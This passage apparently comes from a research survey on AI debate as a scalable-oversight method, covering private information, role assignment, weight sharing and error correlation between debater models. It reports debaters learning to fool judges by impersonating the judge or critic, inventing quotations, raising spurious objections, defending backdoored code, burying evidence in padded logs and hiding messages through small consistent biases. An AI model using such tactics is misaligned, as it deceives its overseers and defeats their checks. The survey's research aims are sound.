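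*Consilience* (2026) summarises results from HiddenBench, a collection of 65 such tasks. Across 15 models, groups that collectively had enough information still often settled on the wrong answer, and larger or generally more capable models weren't reliably better at sharing it. A review of human experiments found that groups spent much more time on facts everyone knew than on facts only one person knew.

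Opposed debaters have stronger reasons than members of the hidden-profile groups both to present facts and to hide them, as with the bridge report. The hidden-profile results therefore don't show whether debaters would reveal more or less than those groups.

None of these experiments tests an adversarial debate before a judge in which one debater has a source that the other lacks. The reading experiments could test this with a small change, by giving the story to only one debater. They would have to report the judge's accuracy separately for debates in which the informed debater was honest and those in which it was dishonest. If the informed debater always won and the cases were split evenly, the judge's overall accuracy would be 50%, even though the judge was always right when the informed debater was honest and always wrong when it was dishonest.

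## How assigned roles and unequal training separate the debaters

Debaters with the same weights and documents still get different instructions, because one must defend an answer and the other must attack it. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that published experiments on debate in 2026, told its proposer never to admit that a solution was wrong and its critic never to admit that it was right. Training can separate the debaters further if the developer updates them separately or rewards them for different things. Most experiments on these differences measure confidence or persuasiveness, which are easy to mistake for knowledge.

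### Two copies that both expect to win

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had each of ten models debate a copy of itself on six policy motions. They told each model that its opponent was equally capable. Each debate had three rounds, and after every speech the debater privately stated its chance of winning.

The copies' average estimate of their own chance of winning was 64.1% after the opening speeches, before either had seen the other's case, and 75.2% after the closing speeches. In 35% of the debates, both copies' final estimates were above 75%. When the instructions said that the chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average estimate started at 50.0% and still rose to 57.1%.

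The two copies' stated chances of winning should add up to 100%, but on average they added up to about 150%. The role made the copies more confident. Private information can hardly explain the excess, because both copies had the same weights and could read every speech from earlier rounds. Each was missing only the opponent's speech from the current round.

Overconfidence could still affect a debate, because a debater that expects to win has less reason to resign when it runs out of useful points. The earlier argument that copies would rarely welcome the same bad test also assumed that their estimates add up to 100%. But the bets in this experiment had no consequences, so they may not predict what a debater would do when its reward is at stake.

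### Arguing against one's own belief

Assigned sides might matter more when a model has to defend something it doesn't believe. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, using four models and questions with no agreed answer, mostly moral dilemmas. They asked each model every question five times, reworded the questions, and kept the 145 on which all four models gave consistent answers. The models then debated one another, arguing both sides of each question, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge.

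All four models were more persuasive when they argued for what they already believed. But when GPT-5 compared a model's arguments for and against that model's own belief, it usually preferred the arguments against. It rated them clearer and more relevant, and they tended to cite more evidence.

If defending the other side had cut the models off from relevant facts, their arguments should have contained less evidence. The experiment therefore shows a difference in persuasiveness, and even that difference may come partly from the judge. When both sides wrote simultaneously, the judge picked the same side of a question 84.5% of the time on average, whoever was arguing for it. Carro and colleagues think the judge's own beliefs played a substantial part in this. If the judge shared most of the debaters' moral views, a debater arguing for its own belief usually argued for the judge's belief too.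 Because the questions had no correct answers, the results can't show whether honest debaters win.

However, a role can change what a copy gets right. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that models that could solve 60–74% of a set of programming problems or puzzles correctly judged whether a proposed solution was right 76–91% of the time. The two ranges aren't directly comparable, since guessing gets about half of the yes-or-no questions right and almost none of the problems. Still, a copy that can't solve a problem may notice a mistake in another copy's solution. Bob's position gives him an advantage here because he reads Alice's attempt before he writes anything.

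None of these experiments measured whether a role affects which facts a copy recalls. It probably does, because facts already in a model's reasoning help it retrieve related ones. A copy told to defend Alaska will spend its reasoning on Alaska and is less likely to recall facts about Bali. A researcher could test this by assigning copies to opposite sides and then asking each to list every relevant fact it knows, whichever side the fact supports.

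### What separate weights allow

Suppose Alice and Bob start with the same weights, θ. Training produces one weight update from Alice's debates, g_A, and another from Bob's, g_B. In self-play with shared weights, the developer applies both updates to a single model, and both debaters then use θ + g_A + g_B. With separate weights, Alice uses θ + g_A and Bob uses θ + g_B, and after many such updates they are different models.

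If a developer fine-tunes only Alice on the passport office's manuals, she may learn about a processing delay that Bob doesn't know about. A log of the documents in her context wouldn't reveal this, because the fact is in her weights, so the judge would also need the training records.

Reinforcement learning is more likely to teach tactics than facts of this kind, because it mostly strengthens what a model already says some of the time. In an early example, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on transcripts of earlier debates about short stories, and then on debates against itself, with the judge's confidence as the reward. Two versions trained this way won 76% and 79% of their debates against the model from before self-play. Every debater could read the whole story, so the trained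 versions won by making better use of the same text.

When two copies of the final trained model debated each other, the judge was about 4 percentage points more accurate than before the training. Arnesen and colleagues found no such improvement when they trained consultants, who have no opponent. They used mismatched debaters to measure skill and matched ones to measure the judge's accuracy, so their figures don't measure how accurate the judge would be if only one debater had been trained.

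Rewards can also separate the debaters. In *MADA-RL* (2026), which trains models to answer questions together, the critic receives the answers of several other agents, called generators, and is rewarded most for being right when they are wrong. The main part of its training signal is twice the difference between its own correctness, 1 or 0, and the generators' average accuracy. A correct critic therefore scores 2 × (1 − 0.25) = 1.5 if a quarter of the generators are right, and 0 if all of them are. As a result, the critic learns most from the questions that the generators tend to get wrong, and if it has separate weights, it could become especially good at those questions.

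Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, combined several of these differences in a test of prover-estimator debate, a protocol in which the prover breaks a claim into parts and the estimator judges how likely each part is to be true. Both started from the same one-billion-parameter Llama model but had separate weights. The estimator learned from correct labels at every iteration, while the prover learned from rewards at every fifth. The debaters came to exploit weaknesses in the estimator or say nothing informative. Guan and Hou conclude that training doesn't reliably find the strategies recommended in the theory. They used very small models and didn't separately measure how much the unequal updates contributed to the result.

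Debaters also learn about the judge's standards during training. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study a model in which the debaters start with only a set of possible judges and must infer from the verdicts which one they face. They prove that in some cases debaters who each pursue their own reward can never learn to give correct answers, although debaters who cooperate can do so after a fixed number of mistakes. Because the verdict depends on both sides' arguments, an opponent trying to win partly controls what a debater can learn about the judge. Both debaters see every verdict in this model, so the failure doesn't require private information.

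### One set of weights with two roles

The fullest test of shared weights so far is a Google DeepMind experiment by Kenton and colleagues, in which one model played both Alice and her critic, Bob, in debates about mathematics problems. Each training batch was split about evenly between Alice's role and Bob's, and both halves changed the same weights. A weaker model judged each debate eight times. If six of the eight verdicts favoured Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

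The two-point rise in Alice's peak accuracy closed about 45% of the gap to a model trained directly on the correct answers, which reached 77.3%. Bob helped more after the peak, by keeping Alice's accuracy close to it. Without Bob, her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, because she learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained text in which she impersonated the judge or Bob.

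Sharing weights didn't make the two roles equally strong. Kenton and colleagues tracked progress by playing Alice from one point in training against Bob from slightly earlier and later points. Bob seemed to stop improving after about 25% of training and Alice after about 40%. Yet in early experiments with no length limit on Bob's critiques, Bob won almost every debate because the judge favoured long ones. The researchers had to limit the critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which they acknowledge may also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle error.

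The instructions mattered less than the reward. One version told Bob to confirm correct solutions, and another told him to give the strongest evidence against Alice. After training, he attacked her solutions and seldom conceded under either version. Alice recovered from instructions to give wrong answers and reached a similar peak accuracy, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win.

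Another experiment tested Bob's ability to assess solutions separately from his ability to convince the judge. The researchers kept Alice fixed and rewarded Bob for correctly classifying her solutions as right or wrong, and he learned to do this well. When they instead rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, he improved only slowly. They suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent or too stubborn. More knowledge would have helped Bob little here, because he could already tell when a solution was wrong.

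Alice could have the same difficulty if she had no chance to reply. With a deliberately weakened judge, Bob often invented quotations from her solution. She knew what she had written, and the solution itself was available as evidence, but the two-turn debate ended before she could point out that the quotations were false. Giving her a rebuttal made the judge more reliable and raised her accuracy, even though she filled many of her rebuttals with capital letters and accusations.

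Shared weights also have drawbacks. What the model learns as Alice can interfere with what it learns as Bob, though separate weights would double the memory needed. Updating the shared weights also doesn't guarantee that both roles will use what the model learned, since it can learn to act differently depending on whether its instructions call it Alice or Bob. No arrangement of weights helps if a debater withholds arguments during training, because, as Kenton and colleagues note, debate gives an accurate signal only when both sides try as hard as they can.

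Another 2026 experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss also used reinforcement learning on mathematics debates, but with a smaller Qwen model and easier problems. The proposer became more accurate, while the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. In Kenton and colleagues' own main experiment, by contrast, the judge remained reliable. They note that Qwen could already solve most of the easier problems at the start, and suspect that this led the other researchers to limit how long it could reason.

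### More attempts for one side

Best-of-N selection gives one side an advantage without any training. The model writes N versions of an argument, and the experimenter keeps the one that does best with the judge. Arcadia Alignment used it to compare debates in which only the proposer had this advantage with debates in which both sides did.

For each of 28 questions from programming contests, visual puzzles and formal mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at about $500 per question. A weaker Qwen model scored every combination. The researchers could then calculate which solution would win if the proposer picked the best of, say, ten solutions, while the critic used either an ordinary critique or the most damaging of ten. They mainly wanted to know whether the winning solution was correct.

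Without a critic, picking the solutions the judge rated highest made the programming answers less accurate. Adding an ordinary critic prevented this. Also picking the critic's most damaging critique made no measurable difference on average, nor did picking the best rebuttals. The critic could evidently do its job with far fewer attempts than the proposer had.

This is some evidence against the worry that a proposer with more samples will find lies that an ordinary critic misses. But the proposer's advantage was small, since picking the best of 10 or 20 solutions gives much less of an advantage than thousands of training steps, and the proposer couldn't reuse a successful trick on later questions. Arcadia Alignment suggests that stronger critics may matter only once the proposer has learned to beat an ordinary one. Its estimates were also too noisy to rule out a small benefit.

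Kenton and colleagues reached a different conclusion about fixed critics. In their preliminary experiments, training Alice against a critic that didn't learn worked no better than training her without a critic, and sometimes worse. They took this to mean that Bob has to train alongside her. The two results may be compatible, because Alice had many training steps to find what a fixed critic missed. But this explanation is a guess, because Kenton and colleagues also changed other parts of the set-up.

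The results also varied between questions, which the average doesn't show. On five of the ten programming questions, a stronger critique made the proposer more accurate, usually because it included a numerical counterexample. On another question, even the best of ten critiques contained no counterexample, and selecting for damaging critiques made the result worse.

One successful critique shows what this kind of selection rewards. The problem asks how many steps a random walk needs, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network with N arms of length M, starting from the centre. The proposer's formula, NM(NM + N − 1), is wrong. It gives 6 for two arms of length 1. A weak critique also got 6, so it missed the error, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. A strong critique gave 4 as the answer and said the formula was wrong, and the judge's estimate fell to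 zero.

The correct answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first end and then an average of four more to reach the other. The strong critique therefore won with a wrong number that happened to support a true conclusion. Selection favours whatever lowers the judge's score, and the critic can lower it without knowing the answer.

A follow-up analysis posted with the results found that averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging critique added little, except on programming questions with rebuttals. Averaging may help partly because different critiques mention different flaws, as the earlier evidence on recall suggests. But it also smooths out the judge's own errors, so the analysis doesn't show how much of the gain came from new information.

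### When the critic is no better than the judge

Debaters that know the same things can still fail to help the judge. Elasky and colleagues had one model, the proposer, solve a problem and a copy of it, the critic, assess whether the solution was correct. The critic was free to agree. A weaker model from the same family then acted as judge and gave a verdict. In the comparison condition, the judge received arguments only from the proposer, which defended its own solution.

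They scored the verdicts with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. If 60.8% of solutions were correct, a judge who approved all of them would score 60.8% on accuracy but only 37.8% on macro-F1. The table shows how much the score changed when the judge also heard from the critic, and how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked the solution themselves.

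| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Checked by judge, without critic | Checked by judge, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
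| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion instead of checking it. With only five pairs, it is hard to tell whether the benefit depended on the critic's greater skill or on the judge checking the critic's opinion. The benefit also depended on how the judge's instructions were worded. Simpler instructions reduced the gain for the larger Qwen pair from 14.0 points to 7.3.

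The proposer and the critic had the same weights and saw the same problem in all five pairs, including those where debate didn't help. For debate to help, the critic also has to notice something that the judge would otherwise miss. Matching the critic's knowledge to the proposer's doesn't ensure this, particularly when the judge is nearly as capable as both debaters.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal's *When does debate help a weak judge* (2026) added mathematics problems, and debate then beat a one-sided defence by the proposer in five of eight cases. Part of that benefit arose because the one-sided defence could lower the judge's score. On mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, 0.682 after the proposer defended it, and 0.746 with debate, so debate only returned the score to about the level reached with the solution alone. The larger Qwen pair scored higher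 with debate (0.690) than with either a one-sided defence (0.535) or the solution alone (0.641).

The judges also tended to follow the critic when it was wrong. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Harder problems account for some of that difference, because they mislead both models. But Elasky and colleagues think much of the benefit came from the judge adopting a better critic's opinion. A commenter objected that letting the critic agree makes this assisted grading, not adversarial debate, and the researchers accepted that their version isn't adversarial. It tests whether a second opinion helps a judge, which is easier than testing whether an honest debater can beat a determined liar.

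### A much larger dishonest debater

In a small hackathon project, Kraak, Lupi and Wilkes tested debates in which one model had a large advantage over its opponent and was trying to deceive the judge. They instructed Llama 3 405B to write programs with a hidden backdoor, a flaw that makes a program misbehave in particular situations. Llama 3 8B argued that each program was malicious, the larger model defended it, and another copy of the 8B model judged the debate. For comparison, the 8B model also inspected the programs without a debate.

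Debate caught 14 of the 34 programs with a backdoor (41%), and inspection without debate caught 24 (71%). Kraak and colleagues conclude that debate can help a more capable model to deceive. Their other figures make this doubtful. Inspection also flagged 28 of the 39 programs without a backdoor (72%), so it was no better than chance at telling the two kinds apart. Debate flagged 36% of the programs without a backdoor. The main difference is that debate made the judge less suspicious of both kinds.

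Only 73 of the 300 programs ran, and neither debater could run code to test what the other said. The experiment also had no debates between models of equal size, so it can't separate the effect of size from the effect of debating. A second 405B model would not have made the debaters fully equal, because the debater that wrote a program knows whether it tried to hide a backdoor and where, while an opponent of any size has to find the backdoor in the code.

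## Whether debaters with different knowledge would be better

A debater with private information can mislead the judge, but it can also tell the judge something that a copy of its opponent would not know. Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, argues that debate is useful only because of differences in what the debaters know. If both know the same things, Young concludes, debate achieves no more than reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a single model trains on an AI judge's scores. Irving and colleagues had suggested using the same weights for both debaters to match their strength, but Young regards that as the one arrangement in which debate has no advantage.

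### What a second model adds

Young's theory treats every possible answer as a point in a high-dimensional space. A model's representation subspace is the part of that space its answers can reach, which depends on what it learned in training. One direction in the space stands for everything that makes an answer good. K_A is the highest score model A can reach alone, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is high if A's subspace contains most of the good direction.

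The private information value, η, measures how much of the good direction lies in the parts of B's subspace that A lacks. Young assumes that a debate can reach any answer that combines the two subspaces. B's additions are at right angles to everything A already has, so by Pythagoras's theorem the combined score is √(K_A² + η²). If A is the better of the two models, the advantage of debate over a single model is

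advantage = √(K_A² + η²) − K_A

Suppose K_A is 0.8. If η is 0, the advantage is 0. If η is 0.1, the combined score is about 0.806, so debate adds 0.006. If η is 0.6, the combined score is a perfect 1 and debate adds 0.2. When η is small, the advantage is roughly η²/(2K_A), so halving the private information cuts the advantage to about a quarter.

Young also relates the advantage to the angle between the two subspaces, which is 0° if they are identical and 90° if they have nothing in common. If the good direction covers both subspaces evenly, debate improves on a single model's score by 0.4% at 10°, 15% at 60° and 41% at 90°. Young infers that the advantage vanishes as models become more alike.

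That doesn't follow in general. Imagine two models that can each use only one direction on a flat sheet, with 1° between them. Any two different directions are enough to reach every point on the sheet. If the good direction is at right angles to A's, then A scores 0 alone and B scores 0.017, but together they score 1. The formula gives these almost identical models a huge advantage because it allows them to stretch a tiny difference into a new direction. Real debaters presumably couldn't do that. But the example shows that, even within the theory, overall similarity doesn't determine the advantage, which depends on whether the difference between the models includes what is needed to answer the question.

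### Shared, one-sided and compositional knowledge

Young applies the formula to three situations. With shared knowledge, η is 0 and a single model can find the best answer without help.

With one-sided knowledge, one debater knows a better answer and the other doesn't. Young argues that competition will bring this answer out, because a debater that withheld it would lose. But the example meant to prove this gives both debaters private information. A perfect answer needs equal amounts of something only A knows and something only B knows, so each scores 0.71 alone and they score 1 together. If only one of them had private information, that debater could reach the best score alone, and debate would have no advantage under the formula. So when Alice has read a file that Bob hasn't, the theory implies that adding Bob achieves nothing. It also doesn't account for the harm Alice could do by lying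 about the file.

With compositional knowledge, the best answer requires combining what the debaters know. For example, Alice might know the passport rules and Bob the flight times, and a workable trip depends on both. In Young's example, an answer scores only as well as the weaker of its two parts, so neither debater can score above 0 alone. Alice proposes her part, and Bob then adds his, although debaters normally have little reason to improve an opponent's answer instead of attacking it.

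Young uses a small game to show when competition would prevent this. One debater, Alice, moves first, and each debater either contributes its knowledge or argues only for its own position. Suppose the answer scores 1 if both contribute, 0.7 if neither does and 0.2 if only one does. Each debater's payoff is this score, plus a bonus, λ, if it argues only for its own position.

If λ is 0.2, Bob will contribute after Alice does, because 1 is more than 0.2 + 0.2. Alice therefore expects 1 from contributing and 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 from competing, so both contribute. If λ is 0.4, Bob would still contribute after Alice did, but she expects 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 from competing, so both compete and the answer scores only 0.7. The debaters stop combining what they know when λ exceeds the difference between the best score and the score when neither contributes, which here is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3.

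### The missing weak judge

The most serious problem with the theory is that it assumes a judge who scores every answer perfectly. A developer with such a judge could train a single model directly on the scores, and an opponent could add only knowledge. But debate is meant for weaker judges. In the debate about counting primes, Bob knows exactly what Alice knows, and he helps by showing the judge where to look. That makes the judge more accurate, but Young's formula doesn't include the judge's accuracy. Elasky and colleagues used a critic that was a copy of the proposer, and they also found that the benefit depended on the critic being better than the judge.

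Young acknowledges that real judges are imperfect, but expects debate and RLAIF to reach the same result anyway when the debaters share their knowledge. The Google DeepMind experiment by Kenton and colleagues contradicts this. Alice and Bob shared all their weights, so their knowledge should have been identical (η = 0), yet Alice reached a higher peak accuracy with debate than with RLAIF and stayed close to it for longer.

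The benefit also depended on how weak the judge was. With the ordinary judge, letting Alice rebut Bob's critique made no difference. Kenton and colleagues also tested a weaker judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Bob's critique alone made this judge more reliable, and adding Alice's rebuttal brought her accuracy almost to the level she reached against the ordinary judge without a rebuttal. Debates between copies can also help human judges, as those between two instances of Claude Opus 4.5 did in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

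Another problem is that the coordination game isn't zero-sum. With λ at 0.2, the two payoffs add up to 2 if both debaters contribute and 1.8 if neither does, whereas the total in a zero-sum game never changes. Both debaters can also collect the bonus, so it rewards a style of arguing instead of a win. An ordinary debate has no shared payoff to make cooperation worthwhile. Young's threshold therefore applies to protocols that reward debaters partly for the quality of their joint answer, and a developer can't use it to predict when a standard debate will work.

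Young's theory also treats any two debaters with the same trained weights as having identical knowledge, even if they have read different documents.

These objections don't rule out a more modest claim. A debater that is a copy of its opponent can help the judge find a flaw, but it can't supply a fact that neither debater has, or correct a mistaken belief that both hold. If a question needs knowledge from two sources and the debaters have only one of them, they can't answer it, however well they argue. Young describes the formula as an upper limit on what debate could achieve. It makes more sense as an upper limit on the knowledge the debaters could bring than as a measure of how much they would help a weak judge.

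### Similar models and shared mistakes

Young offers the theory as an explanation for the results in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, by Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025). They measured how often two models make the same mistakes, after subtracting the agreement that chance would produce. Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, they would choose the same answer about 65% of the time. If they actually agree 80% of the time, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.65)/(1 − 0.65), or about 0.4. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every option.

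Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others, using only their own knowledge to decide what was right. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation was justified, because better models also tended to resemble the judges more. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, a large Qwen model, accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was 10 percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

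They also trained strong models on answers from weaker ones, across 12 model pairs and 15 tasks. The strong model gained more when the two were less alike, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. The correlation weakened to −0.35 after they controlled for the difference in accuracy. They then compared 130 models and found that more capable models made mistakes that were more alike, even when the models came from different developers. This is worrying because people are likely to rely more on AI judges as models improve.

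Goel and colleagues leave debate for future work, and they say they haven't shown that similarity causes these effects. Their judges also had no opponent to point out what they had missed. But the results suggest how two copies might fail together. If Alice's argument contains a false step that she and Bob both believe, Bob will look for a flaw somewhere else.

### Critics from another family

Tests in which one model checks another's work come closer to Bob's job. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. They measured the gain in accuracy from keeping only the answers a checker accepted. If 60% of a solver's answers are right, but 75% of the accepted ones are, the gain is 15 points. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when the checker came from a different model family, such as Llama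 instead of Qwen. The more a checker's solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted.

Stronger models weren't better at improving their own work this way, perhaps partly because they had already checked it. Judging by phrases such as "let me check", Qwen3 models checked their work in 96% of their solutions, while Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models did so in only 1–2%. *Verification Mirage* (2026) also found, on questions about medical images, that every model was more likely to accept its own errors than other models' errors, even after allowing for how lenient each checker was.

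None of these checkers was rewarded for finding errors. A copy trained to attack might look harder for errors that it would otherwise accept, so the figures may exaggerate the blind spots of two debating copies.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each containing five planted errors. One review by a fresh Claude session found 56 of the 150 errors, and one by GPT-5.4 found 64. Both reviews found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two Claude reviews together found 42.7%.

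However, two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair. On the 29 pieces for which Song could compare them, the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52.4% of the errors and the mixed pair found 56.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer than Claude rather than from combining different models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker reviewer from another family, was no better than Claude. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because it came from one of the more favourable pairs of runs and the original text of the Claude reviews no longer exists.

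Choosing a different company's model doesn't guarantee different errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Pairs of more accurate models shared wrong answers more often, even when the models came from different companies.

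Newer frontier models show a similar pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Three judges with that correlation provide about as much evidence as

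3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

independent judges. Frontier models from different companies had about the same average correlation (0.42) as three Gemini models had with one another (0.40). *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) likewise found no clear difference between pairs from the same family and pairs from different families, after controlling for capability and subject.

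These results measure something different from the gains that Lu and colleagues found across families, though the two seem to conflict. Lu and colleagues' clearest contrast was between a model checking itself and one checking a model from another family, whereas most of the correlation studies compared models that were already different from one another. The correlation studies also suggest that the company's name is a poor guide to whether two models make the same mistakes, and that a developer should measure how often two particular models do so on the task in question.

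The least similar model may also be too weak to help. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of frontier models and those of small open-weight models, but the small models chose correctly only 66% of the time. Adding five of them to six frontier models doubled the amount of independent evidence, but the majority vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok together. A weak critic would also violate the requirement that debaters have similar strength.

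Mixed teams don't reliably do better in cooperative discussions either, where models try to agree on an answer. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that they mostly scored between the worst and best single-model teams. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), mixed teams of small models did worse than the better single-model team in six of eight comparisons. On a set of hard arithmetic problems, a Qwen team scored 58.8% and a mixed Qwen and Llama team scored 33.7%. But these discussions had no judge or reward for winning, so the stronger model may have just adopted the weaker one's answers.

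### Blind spots or private facts

If Alice and Bob are copies and have read the same documents, Bob can usually recognise a lie about a fact that Alice knows, but he is likely to share her sincere mistakes. If Bob is a different model, he may notice some of those mistakes, but each debater may also make claims that the other doesn't know enough to contest.

Honest debaters can suffer from this too. Song found that about 9% of the false alarms raised by reviewers from other families seemed to come from the reviewer's own knowledge, most often because the reviewer said that a real tool or feature didn't exist. Suppose Alice correctly recommends a tool released after Bob's training ended, and Bob sincerely objects that there is no such tool. If the judge can't look it up, Alice may lose even though she is right.

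A different model could refute more of Alice's false claims than a copy of her, depending on how often it lacked the facts to check them. Suppose a copy would refute 50% of her false claims, while a different model would refute 65% of those it had the facts to check and only 5% of the others. The different model would refute more overall if it lacked the facts to check fewer than a quarter of her false claims. If it lacked them for half, it would refute only 35%.

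That proportion would probably rise during training, because training rewards lies that Bob can't refute. A different critic might therefore do better than a copy in a test of untrained models, but worse once Alice had learned what the critic didn't know. A copy's blind spots are harder for Alice to exploit on purpose, because she has them too. A developer mainly worried about honest mistakes has more reason to use different models than one worried about deliberate deception.

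Some of the diversity could come from the judges instead. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested panels of AI judges that discussed a debate before deciding. In panels made up of copies of one model, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a correct answer than a wrong one. The reverse was true in panels of different models. Using different models as judges would leave the debaters' knowledge equal, but none of the panel arrangements significantly improved the AI judges' accuracy.

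The trade-off also depends on the task. In a mathematics problem, everything Bob needs is in the question, so a different model can reason differently without either debater having relevant private facts. Lu and colleagues found that checking helped more with mathematics and logic than with questions that depend on factual recall, where a checker needs much the same knowledge as the solver. On recall questions, a different model helps only if it knows the missing fact, and the judge then needs a way to confirm that fact.

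## Ways to give both debaters the same information

The simplest remedy for private information is to share it. If only one debater has read a file, the developer can give it to the other. This works well for short documents but less well for long records of an agent's work, events that happened only once, and each debater's own reasoning, so researchers have proposed other remedies for those.

### Shared files, logs and searches

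Equal access to search doesn't give Alice and Bob the same information, because they will still type different queries and read different pages. A developer could fix this by copying every page that either debater opens into both debaters' contexts. But Alice could then open hundreds of irrelevant pages to bury the one that hurts her case, so the developer would also have to limit how much each debater can add.

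Logs can be very long even if nobody pads them. Kenton and colleagues note that an agent's attempt at a single task can reach millions of tokens. If Alice's log has three million tokens and Bob's context window holds one million, three copies of Bob could each read a third of the log. Each copy would see about 13 of the 39 failures, which would be enough to expose her experiment with 40 settings.

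Some lies show up only when a reader compares two entries. If the two entries are at random places in the log, the chance that the same copy reads both is only one in three. To make sure that at least one copy reads both entries in any pair, the developer could cut the log into six parts and give each of the 15 possible pairs of parts to a different copy. Together, the copies would read 15 million tokens, or five times the length of the log.

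The judge has much less to read, as in the logic-gate protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, where Bob names one bad step in Alice's computation. The researchers call this cross-examination, although Bob doesn't question a saved copy of Alice. The protocol saves the judge's time but not Bob's, because he still has to find the bad step.

Debaters can share arguments in the same way. A reader of Barnes and Christiano's 2020 update suggested that both debaters first write out their full arguments in language the judge can understand. Each would then read the other's text and quote any contradiction or unsupported claim. Someone replied that this would work and was close to how debate would probably run in practice, but only for arguments short enough to write out in full.

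### Observations that change or never recur

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes a protocol, from earlier work by Brown-Cohen and others, for observations that Bob can repeat. The protocol treats search results, sensor readings and similar feedback as a source that everyone can query again, and assumes that each reply is independent of the last. Alice states how likely a particular reply is. If Bob disputes her figure, the judge queries the source many times and checks the figure against the results.

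The protocol requires 192*d*² log 100 queries, where *d* is 150*K*, rounded up, and *K* measures how strongly small changes in the replies can change the final result. If *K* is 1, the judge needs more than 19 million queries to settle one dispute, which would take over seven months at one per second. Numbers in proofs like this are often much larger than needed in practice, but measuring a probability precisely always takes many samples.

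The protocol can't settle what happened on one occasion, such as the alleged server failure at 3 a.m., because querying the server again shows only how it behaves now. Software that neither debater controls has to record such events as they happen, and the developer has to guess in advance what will matter.

The protocol prevents Alice from picking a series of unlikely outcomes that favor her. At each random step, a copy of Alice and a copy of Bob each supply a random number between 0 and 1. The debaters add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. If Alice has given an event a probability of 0.4, it happens, because 0.3 is below 0.4. Neither debater controls the result as long as at least one of the numbers is truly random and neither copy sees the other's.

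Even when Bob can see every observation Alice can, he can't object to everything she does. The judge accepts any figure that is close enough to the truth, so Alice can make all her figures slightly too high without losing. Holland and colleagues show that she can use this pattern to tell the judge something about a question that nobody is debating. The amount she can convey grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose testing for errors that persist over several rounds, because a consistent bias is easier to detect than a single small error.

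### Letting debaters read each other's activations

Irving and colleagues proposed sharing activations, which might give Bob access to Alice's reasoning in a way that sharing documents doesn't. Each debater would receive the other's activations from earlier turns, so that the two would become like one agent competing against itself. Training would treat these activations as fixed inputs, because otherwise Alice could learn to adjust her thoughts to change Bob's moves. Irving and colleagues hoped that lies would then be trivial to discover, even if Bob couldn't refute them.

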